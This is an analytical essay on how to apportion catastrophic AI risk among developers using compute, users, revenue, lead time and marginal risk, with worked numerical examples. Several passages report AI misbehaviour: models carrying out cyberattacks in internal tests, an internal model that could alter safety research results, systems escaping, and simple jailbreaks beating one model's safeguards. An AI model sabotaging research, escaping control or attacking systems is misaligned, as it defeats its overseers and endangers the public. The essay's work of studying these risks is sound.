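If risk is proportional to compute, A has ten times B's risk, so the shares are 91% and 9%. If risk rises with the logarithm of compute above 10^25, A has twice B's risk, because A is two factors of ten above that level and B is one, so the shares are 67% and 33%. If models become dangerous only above a threshold between the two runs, the shares are 100% and 0%.

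There is a case for each of these curves. Proportional risk seems reasonable if the danger comes from how much work AI systems do, though that is a reason to count inference rather than training. The logarithm fits the common finding that each tenfold increase in compute brings a roughly similar improvement, provided that risk rises in step with ability. A threshold suits a specific danger, such as a model becoming able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Heim and Koessler note that abilities can appear to jump even when the loss falls smoothly.

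The shares also depend on each curve's settings. If the logarithm starts from 10^23 instead of 10^25, A is four factors of ten above it and B is three, so the shares become 57% and 43%. If the danger threshold lies below both runs, each developer has half. If more compute never means less risk, the two numbers show only that B's share is between zero and a half.

Even that assumption could fail. Heim and Koessler point out that more capable models may be more accurate and harder to trick, which reduces some risks. They say that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because compute correlates imperfectly with a model's loss, as loss does with capabilities and capabilities do with risk.

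### Better methods, longer thinking and safety work

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6-fold. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter article, gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. At 10-fold, a capability that takes 10^27 operations to reach this year would take 10^26 next year. The same reduction would take more than three years at 2-fold and about seven months at 50-fold.

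This is a serious problem for a fixed legal threshold, but less so for shares. If every developer's methods improve equally, the ratios between their effective compute stay the same, and so do their shares under the proportional curve. The problem for shares arises when developers' methods differ at the same moment.

Those differences appear to be large. The 60-fold estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. A reader replied that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, account for most of the result, arguing that their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If that is right, the estimate reflects progress less than it reflects differences in how much compute companies need for a similar model. In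 the example above, if B's methods were ten times as efficient as A's, all three curves would give each of them half of the risk. Chinese companies are a possible real example of such a difference in efficiency. They own about 5% of the world's AI compute, yet Z.ai's best downloadable model is only about half a year behind the leading closed models at hacking.

Some evidence suggests that raw compute understates the lead of the largest developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. In one comparison described in the Epoch article, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold. If the best methods help most at the largest scale, a developer with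 ten times the compute has more than ten times the advantage. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation across a factor of 100,000.

Reinforcement learning has weakened the link between pre-training and ability. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, which was one of their reasons for ignoring it. A year later, Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training to improve the model's reasoning, and wrote that they would probably not have expected this a year earlier. According to the Epoch article, models improved during the following year without much growth in training compute, and there is too little public data on later training to measure a trend.

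California's practice of counting reinforcement learning therefore looks better than the advice to count pre-training alone. The 6 × N × D rule can still miss most of the compute, because reinforcement learning may require a model to try many solutions before it learns from any of them. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and learning from it took about 10^11. More than 99% of the compute went into producing the training examples.

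Many models also give better answers if they compute for longer before replying, so the same model can be more capable when a user runs it with more computing power. Training compute doesn't reflect this difference. A measure that includes inference, the computing used to produce replies, can reflect it, but also counts every recipe and homework question from OpenAI's roughly one billion users.

Copying a model is much cheaper than training the original. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the EU's guidelines add the original model's compute to a distilled model's total. This helps only if the regulator knows which model was copied.

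Finally, some compute makes AI safer. Developers use the same chips to test models for dangerous abilities, monitor how people use them and study why models misbehave. Suppose two companies each use a million chips, and one of them rents another 200,000 for safety research alone. Its share under the proportional rule rises from 50% to 55%, although the extra work should reduce its risk. Subtracting safety research would be fairer in principle, but it would give every company a reason to relabel other research as safety work, and the boundary between the two is unclear. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training from the legal count because such training can also make models more capable. Counting only the final training run avoids the problem for research and monitoring, but it ignores most of what a developer does with its chips.

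### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of these points. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as an "initial filter" that picks out the few models worth examining, and never proposed it as a measure of how much risk a model poses. Tests of the models themselves should then determine what precautions their developers must take. They compare this to pollution assessment at the US Environmental Protection Agency, where officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and do a full study only if it does.

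A filter can still work with errors that would make a share useless. If the threshold is 10^26 operations and a model took 10^27, an estimate that is off by a factor of two still puts the model above the threshold. Some harmless models will also pass the filter, but a regulator can dismiss them at the next stage.

Defenders also answer the objection about efficiency by pointing out that companies have generally used better methods to train larger and more capable models, not to save compute, so the most advanced models are still among those that used the most. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing the threshold twice a year. They recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26, because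 the current one would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

If the compute threshold rises with the frontier, the filter will miss models that reach older abilities with less compute. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need another law. *The Closing Window* warns that if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. Until then, the filter can identify most of the developers who should be included when calculating shares.

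Heim and Koessler's advice counts against using compute to divide the risk among developers. They recommend attaching only light, provisional requirements to a crude measure and saving burdensome, definitive ones for measures that track risk more closely. A levy in proportion to compute would base a large payment on the crude measure. It would also reward companies for reducing compute even when the risk stayed the same, since a company could halve its payment by finding a way to train the same dangerous model with half the operations.

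## Measuring share by users and revenue

Under a levy based on how much people use a developer's models, a company could not halve its payment by training the same model more cheaply. The argument for this measure is that a model can't hurt anyone unless somebody runs it, and each use carries a small chance of misuse or serious error. The developer with the greatest deployment reach (the number of people, organisations and systems that use its models, and how heavily) therefore creates the most opportunities for harm. Its failures would also do the most damage. If ten thousand companies run the same model, a fault in it reaches all of them at once, and the ones that rely on it most may have no working alternative.

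### Why market share worked for pills

The legal precedent for dividing responsibility by sales is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Between 1941 and 1971, drug companies sold a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of the women who took it developed cancer, which took at least 10 or 12 years to appear. By then it was usually impossible to tell which of about 200 manufacturers had made a particular mother's pills. Judith Sindell sued 11 companies, although the law normally required plaintiffs to prove whose product had injured them.

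The court had relaxed that requirement once before, in a 1948 case where two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and one of them hit him in the eye. It held both hunters liable unless one could show that the shot wasn't his. Both possible culprits were in court then, but the appeal in Sindell's case involved only five of the 200 manufacturers, and perhaps none of them had made the pills. The judges decided that each company should pay in proportion to its share of the DES sold to prevent miscarriage, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills. The plaintiff had to sue companies that together made up a substantial share of the market. Sindell's lawyers said that Eli Lilly and five or six others had produced 90% of the DES in that market.

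Suppose a manufacturer sold 30% of the pills and 1,000 daughters fell ill. About 300 of their mothers would have taken its pills. If the manufacturer pays 30% of the damages in all 1,000 cases, it pays as much as if it had fully compensated the daughters of those 300 mothers. Over many cases, each company therefore pays for roughly the harm it did. In a single case, though, a company might have to pay a woman whom it had very probably never harmed, as Justice Richardson rightly objected in his dissent.

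Market share works as a measure of risk for DES because of several facts about the drug, few of which hold for AI. Every manufacturer used the same formula, so one company's pill was as dangerous as another's. AI models differ widely in what they can do. A million conversations with a model that can help someone make a pathogen are more dangerous than a million with one that can't.

According to Sindell's complaint, pharmacists filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock. If so, a company's chance of having supplied a given mother was close to its share of sales. But an attacker who wants help from AI chooses a model deliberately, and will probably look for the most useful or least guarded one, which may not be the most popular.

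DES also harmed one family at a time, so twice as many pills caused about twice as many injuries. An AI catastrophe could be a single event that kills people who never used the model. The errors would then not average out over a thousand cases, and Richardson's objection would apply in full.

The court counted only sales of DES that could have caused the injuries, leaving out pills sold for other purposes. An AI version might count only the uses that could lead to a given harm. For a cyberattack, the relevant figure might be a developer's share of computer security work. This would be better than counting every conversation, but it requires usage figures broken down by purpose.

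With only about five to eight frontier developers, the AI industry looks more like the blasting cap industry, which the California court also discussed, than the drug industry. Six companies made nearly all the blasting caps in the United States and had left some of their safety work to a trade association. In 1972, a federal court reasoned that they jointly controlled the risk, so each might be liable for injuries even if nobody knew whose cap had exploded. The California court refused to extend this reasoning to 200 drug companies. The reasoning might suit a hidden flaw in a training method that every AI developer uses, because sales have little to do with how such a flaw arises. But the California court also held that copying rivals' tests and methods is ordinary business practice, not a joint plan, so similar methods alone would not be enough.

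The court made manufacturers pay partly because they could insure themselves and spread the cost across the public. But Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). Market share might still be used to set a levy that developers pay in advance, but only if it tracks the risk each developer creates.

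### Three rankings with three leaders

AI use is also harder to count than pills. OpenAI told reporters in late 2026 that ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, including more than 100 million who pay (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg). In February the figures were 900 million and 50 million, so paying users doubled while total users grew by a third. Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion users, but that is a monthly count (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Someone who opens Gemini once a month is in Google's total but would be missing from most weekly counts.

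EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* offers a fairer comparison, though it is a forecast and covers only the United States. It forecasts that 30% of American internet users will use ChatGPT weekly in 2026, 21.8% will use Gemini and 5.4% will use Anthropic's Claude.

Anthropic has fewer users than OpenAI but more revenue, mainly because businesses provide about 80% of Anthropic's sales. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to the company's securities filing, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts this at 1.7 times OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter, which implies about $10 billion for OpenAI.

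Google's share is the hardest to estimate. Its cloud business had revenue of $30.7 billion in that quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), but this includes much more than revenue from Google's own models. Some of it presumably comes from Anthropic, which buys computing power from Google. The table shows how three companies would divide the total under each measure, with figures rounded.

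| What counts | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users in the US (forecast for 2026) | 52% | 38% | 9% |
| Third-quarter revenue, without Google Cloud | 37% | 0% | 63% |
| Third-quarter revenue, with all of Google Cloud | 17% | 53% | 29% |

Each row has a different leader. The true figure for Google's models lies between the second and third rows. The first row counts people twice if they use two chatbots.

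Revenue can also distort the comparison, because developers count resold sales differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, points out that Anthropic includes what its partners keep in its reported revenue, which makes that revenue look larger beside competitors that exclude this portion. If resellers kept a fifth (an invented figure) of Anthropic's $17 billion, excluding that portion would lower its share in the second row from 63% to 58%.

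Prices and advertising also change revenue without changing the risk. Price cuts and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, even though customers used its models more. OpenAI's advertising now brings in about $3 billion a year, according to Huxiu, but showing adverts beside answers doesn't make its models more dangerous. Revenue also leaves out people who download a model and run it themselves, because they may pay its developer nothing.

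Press reports often compare annualised revenue, which projects a year's income from a short period. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and cautions that the two companies may measure revenue differently. OpenAI's figure reached about $50 billion by the end of November. Landymore (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI calculates its figure by adding subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products. Actual revenue for a completed quarter is better evidence than these projections.

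### Tokens, agents and critical systems

The number of tokens a model processes shows how heavily people use it. Rijo reports that Google's models process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for outside software, up 40% in three months. Token counts include use through other companies' apps, which a count of Gemini users would miss. But they don't distinguish harmful uses, such as writing malware, from harmless ones, and a model that generates long reasoning before answering uses more tokens for the same job.

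The share of agent work might be closer to what matters, because agents act on computers as well as answer questions, but the figures are poor. PitchBook (2026), which writes for investors, gives Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 54% of coding by businesses. This covers only one kind of agent work and leaves out agent use by developers' own staff. Epoch AI found that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, which doesn't count as revenue, was recently doubling about every month when valued at the prices customers pay.

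The best measure of dependence would be use inside critical systems such as power grids, hospitals and armed forces, where one contract can matter more than a million subscriptions. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic said this could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue (Fortune, 2026). If an army stopped using a model, the developer's share of critical systems could fall sharply while its number of weekly users barely changed.

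### Three test cases

If a weak model has a billion users and one in ten million of them wants to cause mass deaths, it has 100 would-be attackers. If the model helps them so little that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.01%.

A much stronger model is available only to 50,000 people at a few vetted organisations. If attackers are as common among them as among the public, there is a 0.5% chance that the group includes one, who would have a 10% chance of success, so the risk is about 0.05%. The weak model has 99.995% of the users but a sixth of the combined risk. All these numbers are invented, and good vetting should make attackers rarer among the 50,000.

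Reach still matters a lot in this example. If the developer of the strong model opened it to the same billion people, 100 attackers would each have a 10% chance of succeeding, and at least one almost certainly would. Restricting access is therefore valuable, as long as nobody steals the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, offering it to certain customers but not to the general public.

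A developer can also keep a model to itself. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, its most capable at the time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes the company describing it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", which was until then its strongest named model. Anthropic planned to use Model 2 only internally. The model has no customers and earns no revenue, so its market share is zero.

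Yet Anthropic's staff rely on it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). A model could do harm without having any customers. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview describes how a model with wide access inside an organisation could do harm there, for example by altering the results of safety research.

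There is some evidence that unreleased models can cause trouble. SiliconANGLE reports that in June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The company cited recent incidents of this kind when it raised its estimate of the risk that its models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". The breaches fell far short of a catastrophe, but a measure based on sales would assign no risk to the unreleased model.

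A measure of reach could include internal use by pricing it as if customers had paid, as Epoch did for OpenAI's researchers. Model 2 would then count for something, but probably still too little, because some of its work goes into the training data and software behind later models. Millions of people may eventually use those models, and the sales figures will not show what Model 2 contributed.

### One attacker among a billion users

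Some catastrophes need only one malicious user who succeeds, or one system that escapes. If m people try to cause such a catastrophe with a developer's model, and each independently has a chance p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

The number of ordinary users doesn't appear in this formula. If a hundred million students sign up for homework help and none are attackers, the risk stays the same. Each additional attacker also adds less risk than the one before. When p is 10%, one attacker creates a 10% risk, ten create 65% and fifty create over 99%. A developer with fifty attackers therefore has five times as many as a developer with ten, but only about one and a half times the absolute risk. For an escaped system, m is the number of occasions on which a model could escape, including during the developer's own tests.

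The number of attackers, m, usually rises with the number of users. If the same small fraction of every developer's users are attackers, and p is tiny and equal for all the models, the risk is roughly m × p and each developer's share of it matches its share of users. Those assumptions recreate the conditions of the DES case. They could be about right for two similar chatbots with similar protections, but they fail when attackers prefer a particular model or when one model is much more capable than another.

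More users also bring more dependence, which can lead to harm without any attacker. If ChatGPT suddenly failed or repeatedly gave bad advice, over a billion people could be affected within a week. Only some kinds of catastrophe grow with the number of users in this way. For those, reach is a reasonable measure, and it would be better if it gave extra weight to users who could not manage without the model.

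Finally, Anthropic's current revenue helps pay for its future models. Its spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was more than half of its revenue. It has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly for the same purposes, and Epoch estimates that its spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. Its customers therefore help fund systems like Model 2 that they may never use.

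Investors also provide much of the money. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, nearly five times its third-quarter revenue. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to Huxiu, so its sales can't be covering its spending. But investors care about revenue. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion while its revenue was flat and investors had begun to doubt its growth. Revenue is therefore some guide to who will be able to afford the most dangerous models in a year or two. Once those models exist, their abilities are better evidence of the risk than revenue is.

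## Does the leading developer bear more than those close behind it?

The developer with the most capable model may not deserve the largest share of the risk, even if a model's abilities are the best evidence of its risk. Several other developers usually have models with the same abilities within a few months, and some of them may be less careful.

### The case for the leader bearing more

The argument that the leader bears more starts from the fact that it creates abilities no model had before. As long as no model can carry out a sophisticated cyberattack by itself, the risk from such models is zero. The first company to train one raises that risk. This is hard to dispute, but that company remains the sole source of the risk only until another catches up.

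The leader also shows that the ability is possible. A rival deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on a new training method doesn't know whether it will work. Once the leader has a working model, the rival knows that some method works, and it may learn more from published papers or from people it hires. The argument rests mostly on this premise, but no audit of the companies could confirm it, as with the leader and the fast follower in the race to superintelligence.

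Finally, only the leader can delay a dangerous ability by holding back its model. If it is six months ahead, it can wait six months, and nobody outside the company will have the ability during that time. If the company in third place waits, the ability is available anyway. This is a good reason to expect more from the leader, but having time to be careful doesn't itself create risk. A leader that uses the six months for testing and defence may deserve a smaller share of the risk than one that uses them for sales.

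### How dangerous abilities spread

There is a simple economic reason why the same few companies keep meeting new dangers first and why others meet them later. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance p as a function of i, the money its developer spends on training compute:

p = f(i)

The function f rises over time because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. The same spending therefore buys better performance each year, and this performance effect applies to the biggest spender as well. There is also an access effect, in which a fixed level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

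Suppose a dangerous ability costs $1 billion to reach today and the cost falls tenfold every year. A developer with $1 billion can reach it now, a company with $100 million can reach it in a year, and a research group with $10 million can reach it in two. By then, the first developer's $1 billion buys performance that would have cost $100 billion at the start, and that developer may have encountered a new danger that the research group won't encounter for another two years.

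Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people, when society can prepare. The leading developer can help by using its better model for defence, for example to find flaws in software before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. This may not work in biology, where even a very capable model may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped to design.

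Leaders have lengthened their lead by increasing their spending faster than other developers and becoming more secretive about their methods. The lead ends at once if a leader publishes its model's weights or a thief steals them. It also shrinks if improving an ability eventually stops adding much danger. For example, once a model can guide an amateur through every step of making a weapon, a better model may be little more dangerous, and the followers catch up.

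The leading developer may not be the first to build a model with a dangerous ability. A small laboratory could do so earlier with a specialised biological model, because such models can take much less compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. The company that first builds a model with a dangerous ability also may not be the first to notice that ability. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangers may be discovered only after a model is widely available.

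### The case for the followers bearing more

Followers may have weaker safeguards, which matters most if a model turns out to be impossible to control. Even if the leader recognises the problem and never deploys its model, the access effect keeps lowering the cost of building a similar model until someone less careful can afford it.

Followers also increase the number of developers with a dangerous ability. If each developer has an independent 5% chance per year of having its model stolen, five developers together have a 23% chance of at least one theft per year. A single developer can also withdraw the ability alone, whereas five would all have to agree. Pilz and colleagues think a collective pause is likely to work only while few developers have the ability.

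A follower can also add risk without making any mistakes of its own, by leaving the leader less time to test its model. A leader that would run another three months of tests if nobody were close behind may skip them when a rival is only a few weeks behind, because the delay might lose it the lead. The extra risk then comes from the leader's model, although it wouldn't exist without the follower.

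### Two developers over 24 months

Suppose a leader has a dangerous ability from month 0 and a follower has it from month 6. Each adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe for every month it has the ability, and the risks are small enough that we can simply add them. Over 24 months, the leader contributes 24 × 0.1 = 2.4 points and the follower 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 points, so the leader accounts for 57% of the total. The table shows how this changes under other assumptions.

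| Assumption | Leader's points | Followers' points | Leader's fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One follower, equally risky each month | 2.4 | 1.8 | 57% |
| One follower, five times as risky each month | 2.4 | 9.0 | 21% |
| Three followers, each as risky as the leader | 2.4 | 5.4 | 31% |
| One follower, whose arrival doubles the leader's monthly risk | 4.2 | 1.8 | 70% |

The leader's share also depends on the period measured. With one equally risky follower six months behind, the leader accounts for all of the risk in the first six months, 67% over a year and 53% over five years. A single head start therefore makes little difference over a long period, but the performance effect suggests that the leader will have more than one. If the leader gains a new dangerous ability every six months, and the follower always gets it six months later, the leader accounts for about 63% of the risk over 24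 months, compared with 57% for a single head start.

These fractions are based only on the risk from each developer's own systems. The leader's marginal contribution depends on when the follower would have arrived without it. In the case where the follower is five times as risky, the total is 11.4 points. Suppose that follower would have arrived six months later without a leader to learn from. It would then have had the ability for only 12 months, adding 6 points. Removing the leader would therefore avoid 5.4 points, or 47% of the risk, although the leader's own systems account for only 21%. The leader's Shapley value is 34% of the total.

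This calculation assumes that the leader does nothing to make the follower's model less dangerous. If the follower would add 0.95 points a month without the leader's warnings and defensive work, rather than 0.5, the risk without the leader would be 12 × 0.95 = 11.4 points, the same as with the leader. The leader would therefore have to cut the follower's monthly risk nearly in half to cancel the harm of its head start.

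The table's last row is misleading in the opposite direction. The leader's systems account for 70% of the risk in that row, but with no follower the total would be 2.4 points instead of 6. Removing the follower would avoid 60% of the risk, twice the 30% that its own systems cause.

### How long leads last

Most published measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, with closed ones. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on an index of general ability since January 2026. That is about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months.

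The lag in hacking seems to be somewhat longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the lag has stayed about the same since. Lyptus Research puts it at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*.

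The true gaps may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. Part of that difference may come from how the models are tested, because people who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade their performance.

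Doubling the length of the lead changes the leader's share of the risk only slightly. If two developers are equally risky each month, the leader's share over 24 months is 55% with a four-month lead and 60% with an eight-month lead. A follower five times as risky as the leader has a much larger effect, reducing the leader's share from 57% to 21% in the example, but nobody publishes an estimate of how risky followers are relative to the leader.

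The gap between two closed developers can be shorter, and it is often unclear which is ahead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI had not yet tested other companies' leading models on that network, so the result doesn't establish who leads in hacking, and a different company could lead in biology.

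### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, calls Mythos Preview the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted to give defenders a head start. The organisations in Project Glasswing used the model to find more than 10,000 security flaws in critical software.

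Outside evidence supports the claim of a large jump, at least in exploiting security flaws, which means working out how to use them to break in. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes this from finding flaws, and combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same spring, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). People who had called the two models equal were relying on an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

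Mythos Preview also did better than GPT-5.5 in AISI's simulated attacks. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. These were small networks with no active defences, and the attacker started with access to them, so real targets would be harder.

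The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Mythos Preview fits the existing trend after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed, though he considers the renewed ability to make models bigger a break in itself. If size explains most of the jump, other developers with enough compute could have made it without Anthropic's example. OpenAI can hardly have planned and trained GPT-5.5 in response to the Mythos announcement that April, so at least one follower was already close to the same ability. This weakens the claim that followers depend on the leader to show them what is possible, though a developer with less money and fewer researchers may still do so.

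It is harder to say how much the head start was worth. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as much. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

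The head start lasted about five months. By September 2026 Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, and it too could build complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the comparison calls for some caution.

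A security fix that is public but hasn't yet reached users shows attackers where the flaw is. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The flaws that defenders found during their five months therefore remain useful to attackers until people install the fixes.

Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's next model in the series, was released in June 2026 and held its lead for about as long. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, and AISI found that it performs about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulations. In both cases, a model that anyone could download followed the leading closed model within months. This pattern resembles the row of the table in which the leader's fraction is 21%, although the real ratio of monthly risks could be well above or below five.

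### A promise for the leader only

Anthropic has made one commitment that applies only when it is clearly ahead. The commitment is in Appendix A of version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, and it applies if Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

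This follows the reasoning that only the leader has time for caution, and it also shows how a follower takes that time away. Once a competitor gets close, Anthropic no longer has to wait, even if its own model is as dangerous as it was the week before.

A model counts as "highly capable" here if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is a plausible reason for much of the increase. The July revision made clear that progress has to speed up, so a model doesn't qualify if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. A lead in hacking doesn't count, so Mythos Preview's lead in April could not have triggered the commitment by itself, and Anthropic restricted that model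 without being bound to.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, call this "a very high bar". They also note that Anthropic's old policy began with strict protections, which it could relax if competitors did not have similar ones, while the new policy begins with weaker protections and adds stronger ones only if others do or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Williams and Freund still came to see the rewrite fairly positively, because they had doubted that Anthropic would keep its earlier promise to pause and preferred that it be honest about this.

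In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi makes a harsher criticism, objecting that Anthropic itself decides whether its argument is strong enough. He also points out that the appendix omits the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with worse safety measures. The other two scenarios in the appendix concern competitors whose safety measures are strong or better than Anthropic's own. In April 2026, after his criticism, Anthropic added that it may consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The current version says it would "strongly consider" pausing, which still leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time.

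The requirement for clear evidence may be an even bigger weakness. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Developers keep some of their best models to themselves, as Anthropic did with Model 2, so a company can rarely be sure that no rival is about to catch up. Under the current wording, a leader that is unsure of its lead doesn't have to delay. Anthropic could reverse this by promising to delay unless it had clear evidence that a competitor was close. It would then sometimes mistakenly give up its lead to a less careful rival, but the promise would apply in many more of the cases where the leader does have time to delay.

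## Measuring share by what a model adds to those already available

Once a competitor has caught up, a company can argue that releasing its own model changes very little, because anyone who wants to misuse AI can already do so with the competitor's model. On this view, a company's share of the risk depends only on what its models add to what people could already do. If they add nothing, the company has no share, however powerful its models are.

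The view is appealing because safeguards have drawbacks. Filters that stop people designing pathogens also block some legitimate biologists, and months of testing delay useful products. If a filter just sends attackers to another company's unfiltered model, the public bears the filter's drawbacks without being any safer. The view also has a practical advantage. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that a difference in risk is generally easier to measure than a total, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating absolute probabilities. For example, nobody knows how likely an amateur with a chatbot is to make a pathogen, but researchers can give one group of amateurs the chatbot and another group only a search engine, and compare how far they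 get.

Companies call this difference marginal risk. It equals a company's marginal contribution only if the baseline is the world without that company, and companies often use other baselines.

### What four companies now promise

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon did so only loosely, by counting what a model adds to the tools already available. Anthropic, Google and Meta have since published new versions of their frameworks, and these differ in how much they rely on the comparison.

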